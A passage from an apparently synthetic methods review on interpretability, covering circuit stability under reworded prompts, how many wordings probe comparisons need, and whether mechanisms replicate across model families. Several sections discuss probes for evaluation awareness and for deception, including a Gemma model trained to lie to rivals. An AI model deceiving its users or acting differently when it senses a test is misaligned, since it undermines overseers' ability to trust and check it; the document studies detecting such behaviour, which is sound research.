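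Prompts that the model responds to weakly have relatively poor circuits. One proposed explanation is that the most important edges contribute much less on these prompts than on prompts with a strong response, while the minor edges contribute about the same. The minor edges then make up a larger share of a smaller total, and a circuit of fixed size leaves most of them out.

This accounts for extreme ratios, but it doesn't answer the objection from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, which uses KL divergence and so doesn't divide by the model's preference. Wu and colleagues also recommend adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, but errors in opposite directions would then cancel out, as the ICLR reviewer of the Mary-and-John paper complained. Adding up the absolute gaps between the model's and circuit's scores and dividing by the model's total would avoid both problems. In the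 earlier example, where the model scores +1 and +5 and the circuit +5 and +1, the error would be 8/6, or 133%.

### Rewording the instructions to a judge

Feldhus and colleagues report much more stable circuits. They tested two kinds of rewording on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The milder kind changed only the instruction, for example from "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The stronger kind also renamed the labels in the prompt, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". They then found new circuits with the reworded prompts, and the table gives the overlap with the original circuits for the 200 highest-scoring edges.

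| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammar | 73.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen, similarity of two sentences | 66.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, whether one sentence follows from another | 74.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemma, grammar | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemma, similarity of two sentences | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemma, whether one sentence follows from another | 53.5% | 44.4% |

Qwen's 74.9% compares with a split-half ceiling of 65% to 70%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

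The overlap can exceed the split-half ceiling because the two halves contain different sentences and half as many examples each, while the reworded prompts ask about the same sentences as the originals. The split-half figure is therefore too low to be a ceiling for this comparison, and matching it doesn't prove that the rewording had no effect. A fairer ceiling would come from equally large samples, with the same sentences used for both wordings.

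The conclusion also fits Qwen better than Gemma. For Gemma, 100-edge circuits found on two halves of the same data overlapped by 77% on sentence similarity and 65% on whether one sentence follows from another, while circuits found with reworded instructions overlapped by only 59% and 54%. On grammar, the overlap was higher for reworded instructions (56%) than for the two halves (35%).

Renaming the labels had a larger effect, reducing the overlap in all six rows by 5 to 24 points. Three of the results fell within the 24% to 49% that Feldhus and colleagues give for circuits from *different* judging tasks. So changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" and rephrasing the question can make two circuits for one task about as different as circuits for two tasks. The attention heads and feed-forward layers involved were more stable, with an overlap of 55% to 86% at the same size. Claims about which components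 take part therefore hold across templates better than claims about how those components connect.

### One circuit, tested on other sentences

Researchers can also test whether the same circuit still controls the model's answers on new text, rather than measure the overlap between two circuits. The preprint *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The researchers found their circuit with prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which the model should continue with "is". The circuit contains one attention head and 18 neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward layers).

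They measured two effects. *Necessity* is the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves when they copy in the circuit's activations from the matching prompt, "The keys to the cabinet". A sufficiency of 100% means that copying them in has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

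| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Same template, new words | 78% | 83% |
| A relative clause in which "key" is the subject | 86% | 89% |
| A relative clause in which "key" is the object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 natural sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The circuit keeps most of its effect on sentence structures not used to find it and on text from Wikipedia articles. This is the best evidence in these studies that a circuit found with a single template can extend to natural text.

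Several choices made the test more likely to succeed. Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and describe it as one route through the model, not the complete mechanism. Another head also carries some of the information. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb, so the researchers have to locate both positions in each new sentence before testing the circuit. The test shows that the circuit works when the researchers supply these positions, but not how the model itself identifies the subject.

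The circuit also failed on templates with an added adverb. An adverb adds only one word, but if it comes just before the verb, the model has to predict the verb from a different kind of token. The amount of text that changes may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a circuit will transfer.

### Circuits for errors

The preprint *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on school maths problems. It uses "circuit" in a different sense, to mean a small set of rows in the feed-forward layers' weight matrices whose removal corrects a model's mistakes. The study collected five types of mistake from each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 similar problems per type. Removing less than 1% of the rows raised accuracy by an average of 87 points in Qwen and 75 in Llama.

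They then had another language model rewrite each problem with the same names, numbers and answer but a different sentence structure. Without searching again, they removed the original rows and tested the models on the new wording. Accuracy rose for all ten types of mistake, by an average of 15 points in Qwen and 46 in Llama. In the best case, Llama's accuracy on a set of percentage problems rose from 26% to 92%. In the worst, Qwen's accuracy on a set of problems about changing quantities rose from 17% to 25%.

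Liu and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture something about the reasoning error and don't merely respond to words in a template. The consistent gains support this, but on the rewritten problems Qwen kept only about a sixth of its original improvement and Llama about three fifths. Some of that loss may be unrelated to wording, because the search for circuits had used four fifths of the original problems, which probably inflated the original gains. The rewritten problems also kept the same numbers and answers, so part of the remaining gain could come from fitting those particular problems. Testing rewritten versions of problems held out from the search would separate these possibilities.

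Rewording also raised Qwen's accuracy before any intervention, from 2% to 28% on the problems with a misleading premise. Intervening on the circuit can't correct errors the model no longer makes, so its effect on the new text has to be measured against the model's original accuracy on that text.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Change in the text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence structure | Overlap of circuits for single prompts | Almost zero between two groups of templates |
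| Feldhus and colleagues | Instruction, then labels | Overlap of circuits averaged over prompts | 54–75%, then 42–56% |
| Yao and colleagues | Sentence structure, natural text | Effect of one fixed circuit | Necessity of 67–86%, against 78% originally |
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence structure of maths problems | Effect of one fixed circuit | About 17% of the original gain in one model, 62% in the other |

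The model matters. With the same method and the same rewording of the instruction, Qwen's circuits overlapped by 12 to 21 points more than Gemma's. In the maths study, transfer was much better in Llama than in Qwen, although the two models had different sets of mistakes. But no two of the four studies tested the same model in the same way, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the other differences between the studies.

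The circuit found also depends on the search method. Feldhus and colleagues repeated their searches with a second way of computing gradients. On identical prompts, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 42% on average, about as low as the overlap after renaming the labels. A researcher who compares circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for an effect of the template.

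The size of the rewording is the best-supported explanation within a single study, because Feldhus and colleagues varied only the size and kept the model, task and method the same. It could also help explain why the circuits from the agreement templates overlapped so little, since those templates differ in sentence structure and in the position of the important noun. But the circuit in Pythia-1B transferred across structures that also differ a lot, so size can't be the whole explanation.

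Sharing parts is also different from having the same effect. Two circuits can share few parts and both work. In the earlier example with five heads, two pairs each reproduced the full model's score, but only one of the three heads they used was in both pairs, an overlap of 33%. Two circuits could also share 95% of their edges and one could still fail, if it lacks the only link to the output.

Wu and colleagues found both outcomes in a small example. They compared the circuit for the prompt about senators with the circuit for "The teachers the parent". The circuits share 164 of the 1,302 edges found in either (12.6%). They then ran each prompt with the other prompt's circuit and measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

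| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Wu and colleagues present the second row as a warning, because the borrowed circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb forms. In the first row, the overlap was just as low, but the borrowed circuit kept most of the preference for the right forms, so overlap alone couldn't have predicted either result.

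This is a single pair of prompts, which the preprint uses to show that a reversal can happen. A larger experiment would do much to settle the disagreement. Researchers would find one circuit for each group of agreement templates, run it on many prompts from the other group, and report both overlap and effect. If the circuits transferred despite the low overlap, the near-zero figure would mostly reflect the many routes available inside the model. If they did not transfer, the claim that a task has no single circuit would be much stronger.

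### What each kind of new text establishes

Authors who face this objection can test their circuit on held-out templates, paraphrases or natural text. The tests support different claims.

A *held-out template* is one that the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. If the circuit also works on this template, that shows it doesn't depend on the exact frame. The test takes little work because the researchers only need to run the existing circuit again. In the invented study, they could put the team before the city and replace "works for" with "belongs to". But the same people usually write all the templates, and they tend to keep the same short sentences and put the question at the end. Changing the features that the circuit might depend on, such as the last word before the answer, is more informative than adding ten templates that all end the same way.

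*Paraphrases* keep the facts and the answer fixed, so any change in the result must come from the wording. They most directly address the objection that the circuit responds to particular words. Researchers can generate them with a language model but must check that the meaning is unchanged, that the clean and corrupted versions still align, and that the model under study still shows the original behaviour. If they use the paraphrases to search for a new circuit, they also need a split-half ceiling to interpret its overlap with the original.

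*Natural text* shows whether the circuit matters in sentences that nobody wrote for the experiment. It is the only one of the three that supports a claim about ordinary use, and it takes the most work. Yao and colleagues had to construct the matching sentence for each WikiText example by hand, which helps explain why they had only 80. Researchers also can use only sentences that they can turn into such pairs, so even a natural sample leaves out much of the text in which the model applies the same rule.

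Authors can also narrow the claim. Franco and colleagues (2026) propose describing circuits for templates instead of whole tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. A circuit then holds across its task by definition, so this approach is useful only if researchers can predict which new prompts belong to the set. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so yet. Until then, authors who have tested one template can name it in the claim, as in "this circuit compares teams in prompts of the form 'NAME works in CITY on floor FLOOR for the TEAM team'".

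## How many prompt wordings does a comparison of probe scores need?

Researchers often compare models by building the same kind of probe for each and reporting that one model scores higher, or that scores rise with model size. Suppose the researchers in the invented study compare two models this way, using 1,000 prompts from their template. They could limit their claim to that template, but readers usually want to know which model would score higher in general, and another template might reverse the order.

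### A thousand prompts, one wording

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this statistical problem in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument that the words and sentences in an experiment have their own quirks, just as the participants do, and that the analysis has to allow for both.

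Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, give an example from brain imaging. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and researchers want to conclude that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Scanning more people makes them surer about these six words but not about other nouns and verbs. If they treat the words as fixed, their conclusion applies only to those six. To generalize to nouns and verbs, they have to treat the words as a *random factor*, meaning a sample from a larger population, and estimate how much the result would change with a different sample.

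Ignoring this can produce many false findings. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that tests that account for variation between participants only, or between items only, can in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Adding participants can make the overstatement of an effect worse. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between stimuli, accounting for it shrank the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

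Barr and colleagues describe an imaginary cat-food test that yields 56 measurements from only seven cats. A study with 1,000 prompts from one template is like a test with 1,000 measurements from one cat, because the prompts contain many names and cities but only one wording for the question and the description of the two people.

Suppose the probe scores 96% on those prompts. The standard error from the sample of prompts is about 0.6 percentage points. If accuracy also varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error for wordings in general is √(0.6² + 4²), or about 4 points. It would still be about 4 points with 100,000 prompts from the same template. Using ten wordings with 100 prompts each keeps the total at 1,000 prompts and reduces the standard error to √(0.6² + 4²/10), or about 1.4 points.

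### Thirty-six pairs of framings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël measured how much wording matters for probes of evaluation awareness. Such a probe uses a direction in activation space, which is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts that present a task as a test and on prompts that present it as ordinary use. The model's score is the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC along that direction at the best layer, measured on a separate set of 400 test items.

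Noël wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings and combined them into 36 pairs, always around identical task text. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of these pairs. Each pair combines the same test framing, which says that supervisors are monitoring the session, with a different ordinary-use framing.

| Model size | Agent partway through a job | Service answering an app's requests | Private everyday chat |
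|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.242 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| 3 billion | 0.189 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| 7 billion | 0.217 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Correlation with log of size | +0.94 | −0.02 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the private chat would report that it shrinks. The decline in the private chat depends almost entirely on the smallest model, since the other three scores are within 0.002 of each other. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

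Correlations over four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël checked whether the trends were stable. He repeatedly split the test items into halves and calculated each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for using only half the items. The slopes therefore depend much more on the framing than on the choice of test items, but four models are still too few to establish a trend for any framing.

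Two earlier studies reported trends in opposite directions, and Noël attributes the disagreement to wording because both published correlations fall within his range. But that range covers nearly every possible correlation, and the two studies tested mostly different models. Wording could explain the disagreement, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, each using half the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, so they were nearly identical. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°.

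Part of this contrast comes from the method. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task text, so subtracting their activations removes much of what the text contributes. A single text gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the final one. In another study, where the prompts' surface form varied between items, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138. The 0.9995 therefore shows that adding task texts would not improve Noël's directions, but other probes may depend more on their items.

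### The generalizability coefficient

To separate the effects of models, wordings and items, Noël uses generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores that depend on who marks the test and which questions it contains. For a comparison of models, the *generalizability coefficient* is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' average scores over all possible wordings and items. The terms σ²ₘw and σ²ₘᵢ measure how much the differences between models change with the wording and with the items, respectively, and σ²ᵣ covers the remaining variation. The study uses k wordings and n blocks of items. A coefficient near 1 means new wordings and items would give nearly the same differences between models, and a coefficient near 0 means they would give quite different ones.

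With one pair of framings and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance in scores. This share is lower than the coefficient because the total includes effects that shift every model's score equally, which don't affect a comparison.

The formula shows why adding items barely helps. With σ²ₘ set to 1, the reported results imply that σ²ₘw is about 46, σ²ₘᵢ about 3.4 and σ²ᵣ about 5.

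- With one wording and one block of items, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) = 0.018.
- With one wording and unlimited items, the last two terms disappear, leaving 1/(1 + 46) = 0.021.
- With unlimited wordings and the four blocks of items in the study, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54. Noël gives 0.541.

With unlimited wordings and a single block of items, the coefficient would rise to about 0.23, roughly ten times as high as it could get with unlimited items and a single wording.

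### Nine, ten or fifty-six

Researchers conventionally aim for a coefficient of 0.80. Given the variances that Noël measured in the Qwen2.5 models, a study with four blocks of items could not exceed 0.541, however many wordings it used. By the same formula, a study with ten times as many items would need nearly 300 wordings to reach 0.80.

Noël's main recommendation is to use about nine wordings, assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. The assumption is generous because each published score came from a single wording, so some of the spread is probably the wording effect that using nine wordings is meant to average out. But for OLMo-2, another series of models, the variances measured in the experiment gave a similar number, ten.

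A stricter calculation, which treats the two sides of each pair as separate sources of variation, requires 56 test framings. The difference matters because pairing six framings with six others gives 36 combinations, but not 36 independent wordings. When Noël analysed the combinations as independent, the coefficient for the whole design was 0.629, but the correct analysis gave 0.257. In the invented study, combining six descriptions of the employees with six versions of the question would likewise produce 36 templates, but only six independent examples of each part.

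Ten wordings is therefore a reasonable minimum for similar comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee that a comparison will be reliable. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint whose main variance analysis covers four models from one family. Noël designed the wordings himself instead of sampling them from published studies, and the size of the wording effect depends on how much the wordings differ. When he repeated the experiment on Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the choice of model accounted for 3.2% and 13.1% of the variance, respectively. In both series, differences between models still depended more on wording than on items.

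Deception probes provide some independent support. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish activations under instructions to be honest from those under instructions to deceive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

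These shares may overstate the effect of wording, because the instructions didn't all mean the same thing. Of the 57 pairs that Natarajan and colleagues generated, 23 targeted a specific behaviour, such as telling a white lie or forging something, and seven of those 23 were controls that involved no deception. The other 34 mainly varied how the instruction expressed the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. A study of wording alone should use only prompts that ask for the same thing, or it will count differences in meaning as noise.

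### Instructions that move a truth probe

Some changes of wording affect a probe much more than others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" are true. They presented each statement either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe directions for simple facts in the two versions were almost at right angles to each other. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested on statements with the question.

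Poulis and colleagues compared four differently worded instructions and found that the resulting directions were highly similar. Ten paraphrases of "Is this correct?" may therefore give consistent scores without showing much about how the probe would do on bare statements. Researchers need wordings that cover the range of prompts in their claim, and using many paraphrases doesn't guarantee that.

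Control experiments suggest that the prompt's ending affects the direction more than the question does. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the word "Answer", the direction was close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. All four instructions ended with "Answer:", which may partly explain why their directions agreed.

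The cue explains only part of the effect. When an unrelated phrase, "Green table running bright", replaced the question and the cue stayed, the direction still moved, but less than with a real instruction. The instructions also made probes trained on arithmetic better at recognising true facts in Llama, but the unrelated phrase did not.

### Labels that always coincide

Adding wordings can't help if two possible labels agree under all of them. Jayabahu's preprint *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this *perfect aliasing*. In its experiments, a prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

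With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer (the one the task calls for) are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on ally prompts can call it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe, because the training labels are identical. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so if the probe has an AUROC of *A* for the truth, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 1 − *A*.

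Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied on every rival prompt. A probe trained on ally prompts then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still decodable. With only the first probe's score, a reader could conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

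The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples of lying, so separating the labels doesn't explain all of the improvement. The probe may also be reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. The experiment is still strong evidence that a score below chance doesn't mean information about the truth has disappeared. Likewise, fifty templates would not separate team from city if they were filled from the staff list that gives each team its own office.

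### Refitting a probe for each prompt

If researchers compare prompts within one model and train a new probe for each prompt, a change in the score can come from the model's activations or from the new probe.

Jayabahu tested the effect of wording with 14 versions of a system prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B to lie to rivals. He trained a new probe on ally prompts for each version, and the AUROCs for the truth on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. He also trained one probe on a reference version and applied it unchanged to all 14. This *frozen* probe's AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

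The two methods disagreed most on the version where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same test prompts. Both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally prompts, so ordinary validation would not have revealed any difference between them. The model's behaviour did not explain the variation in the new probes' scores either. In two versions it lied to rivals about 80% of the time, but the new probe scored 0.998 in one and 0.080 in the other.

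A frozen probe isn't always better than a new one. Jayabahu trained probes on prompts that stated the secret value, then applied them unchanged to prompts from which the model had to infer it. One probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. A low score for a frozen probe may mean that the model encodes the information along a different direction, while a low score for a new probe may mean that it learned a different property from its training data. Reporting both scores helps distinguish these cases.

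Researchers can't transfer a frozen probe between two models, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed counterpart in the other's. They can instead train one probe per model on several wordings together, freeze it, and test it on new wordings. Training on several wordings also prevents the probe from relying on features that occur in only one of them.

### Crossing wordings with items

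The most direct answer to the objection is to run every item under every wording in every model. In the invented study, the researchers would put the same pairs of employees into each of ten templates. If they used different employees for each template, a template could look harder only because its employees were harder to compare.

Researchers comparing probe scores should calculate the uncertainty over wordings. Suppose one model averages 92% and another 90% over six wordings, with 1,000 prompts per wording. The first model's score minus the second's is +5, +3, −2, +4, −1 and +3 points for the six wordings. Treating all 6,000 prompts per model as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 3 points for the average difference, which favours the first model. An interval calculated from the six differences runs from about −1 to +5, so it is unclear which model would score higher with other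 wordings.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He found that the usual 95% intervals, which are based only on variation between items, contained the true value less often as the number of items increased. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompt or grading model.

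Wording doesn't always matter this much. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. These results concern models' answers rather than probes, but they are a good reason to measure the effect of wording before deciding how many wordings to use. He recommends running a small pilot study that varies every factor that might matter, then spending the rest of the budget on the factors that do.

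Researchers should also report the score for every wording, as Noël recommends. An average can hide a reversal, and a single reported score could be the most favourable of several. They should describe the rest of the procedure just as fully. Noël found 12 ways to compute the scores that were all consistent with published descriptions, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor in that analysis. A different kind of line break in the prompt file once reversed the sign of a main result.

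Probes need only activations, not generated text, so running them on more wordings takes only a modest amount of extra computing. Writing good wordings may take longer than running them. All the primary experiments in Noël's preprint, on ten models of up to 7 billion parameters, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

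## What does evidence from one model support, and what do more model families add?

The hypothetical study about Ana and Ben used one model. Even if the researchers varied every field, patched carefully and repeated the work under ten wordings, a reviewer could still object that the finding may hold only in that model. A model from another developer might compare the two teams in different layers or with different components.

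Noël found that the choice of model explained as little as 0.8% of the variance in probe scores. That doesn't answer this objection, because two models can get the same score and still work differently inside.

### Existence claims and general claims

If the evidence from one model is sound, it shows that at least one language model compares the two teams before it answers. That refutes any theory that implies language models can't do this, but it doesn't show that most of them do.

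Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes idiographic research, which studies an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. He treats each trained model as one instance, defined by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A paper about "language models" therefore generalises from a sample of instances to a population. Trott argues that researchers have trouble specifying that population and justifying their choice of instances.

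### Four sizes are not four tests

Suppose the researchers repeat the study on four sizes of Qwen2.5 and find the same comparison of teams in all of them. The four models share a developer, an architecture and most of their training recipe, so whatever produced the mechanism in one probably produced it in the others too. Statisticians would calculate an effective number of independent observations,

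n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between results from the same family. If ρ were 0.8 (an invented figure), four sizes would count as 1.2 independent models. Even an unlimited number of sizes would count as only 1.25.

Repeating a study within a family is still useful, because each kind of repetition rules out a different explanation.

| What the researchers vary | What stays the same | What a repeated result makes less likely |
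|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Architecture, size and data | An accident of the starting weights |
| Training stage | The model and its data source | A result peculiar to one checkpoint |
| Size | General design and data | A result peculiar to one size |
| Training method | Starting model and the behaviour taught | An artefact of one way of training |
| Family | Basic transformer design, and often much of the public text | Dependence on one developer's recipe |
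| One architectural feature | Everything else | Dependence on that feature |

A study can cover fewer model families than its model names suggest. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, studied 17 models under the names GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. But the four DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further, and they mostly recalled facts in the same way as the models they came from. Grouped by origin, the sample contains eight Qwen models, four Llama, four GPT-2 and one GPT-J.

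### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Before researchers can ask whether two models share a mechanism, they have to decide what would count as the same one. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 1 in layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same design and data. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms may correspond:

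- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they appear at about the same point in training.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, such as by receiving input from the same type of head.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region or have a similar geometry in the space of weights or activations.

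He considers functional correspondence the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other axes let researchers state exactly what they expect to carry over to other models. For example, they could predict that other models also have a head that compares teams, or make the separate prediction that other models compare teams two thirds of the way through their layers.

Trott tested the positional and developmental axes on *1-back heads*, attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated

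R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that token i gives to the token before it.

In models of every size, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and positions matched poorly between sizes. A mechanism's exact location is therefore likely to change with a new seed.

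The agreement in timing is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the training curves of two seeds of one size, and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Pythia's early checkpoints are also far apart, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. Trott measured where the heads attend, but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study does not test the functional axis.

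### Circuits over training and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested function by searching for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used the Mary-and-John task and three others, and required each circuit to achieve at least 80% of the full model's performance.

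Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance on the task stayed stable.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M does the Mary-and-John task. Some heads detect the repeated name, a second group uses this to steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. For each step, they then divided the effect of knocking out the identified heads by the effect of knocking out everything that could contribute to that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed and were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

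This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when different heads carry it out, and that studying a small model can show how larger models in the same family do a simple task. However, Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the larger models used, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

A second model family can show which parts of a finding carry over. The general mechanism in GPT-2 small also appears in Pythia, but one type of head has the opposite effect. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the right name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, heads of the same type lower the logit of the wrong name instead, which helps the model answer correctly.

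All the Pythia models were trained on the same dataset, which Tigges and colleagues suggest may explain why they learned the tasks at similar points in training. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results apply outside the Pythia family, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### Factual recall in seventeen models

Earlier work on GPT models located factual recall mainly in early feed-forward layers. Choe and colleagues tested whether this holds in other models, using three interventions at the last token of the subject (for example, a person's name).

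The *restoration* test added noise to the subject and patched activations in one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. The *severing* test restored an activation but kept one type of layer in its corrupted state, to measure how much of the recovery disappeared. The *knockout* test set the outputs of five neighbouring layers of one type to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were still related to the subject.

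| Model | Where restoration and knockout locate recall | Recovery lost by severing attention | Recovery lost by severing feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early feed-forward layers | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Early feed-forward layers | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Early attention layers | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Early attention layers | 0% | 84% |

Restoration and knockout show a difference between model families, but severing shows feed-forward layers playing a larger role than attention in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can bypass a severed attention layer. That is plausible, but it means the main finding, that the families differ, depends on which intervention a researcher trusts.

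Of the two methods that show a difference, knockout gives better evidence because it doesn't use noise. Restoration uses the same strength of noise that produced a feed-forward peak in Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL, and that peak barely appeared when they swapped words instead.

The larger sample also contains exceptions. In the knockout test, Llama 3.1 8B depended on early feed-forward layers, as the GPT models did, while Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention layers, as Qwen did. One of the distilled Qwen models gave inconsistent results. So the study gives good reason to doubt that all such models recall facts in early feed-forward layers, but it doesn't show that each family has its own method. Choe and colleagues describe the difference as architectural and say its causes remain unclear.

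### Architecture or training recipe

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes an architectural cause for differences of this kind. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what it attends to and what it copies. In *grouped-query attention*, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values.

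Venkatesh compared three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5 by knocking out attention heads, most damaging first, until performance had fallen by 80%. On the Mary-and-John task, this took two heads in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it took 22 heads in the Pythia model and six in the Qwen model, and on factual recall it took 50 and one. He concludes that grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, concentrates circuits in a few heads and matters more than model size.

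The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that he can't separate their effects from those of the attention design. He also gave Pythia plain sentences about facts to complete but asked Qwen questions, so the difference in prompts could explain some of the gap in factual recall.

The head counts may not be comparable either. Venkatesh explains that knocking out one shared set disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set, so six knockouts could disable as many as 36 heads, more than Pythia's 22. For both names and facts, the single crucial location in the larger Qwen models is in the first attention layer. Damage there may disrupt the model's processing of any text. The control for the Mary-and-John result doesn't test for this because it uses a randomly chosen head from a middle layer.

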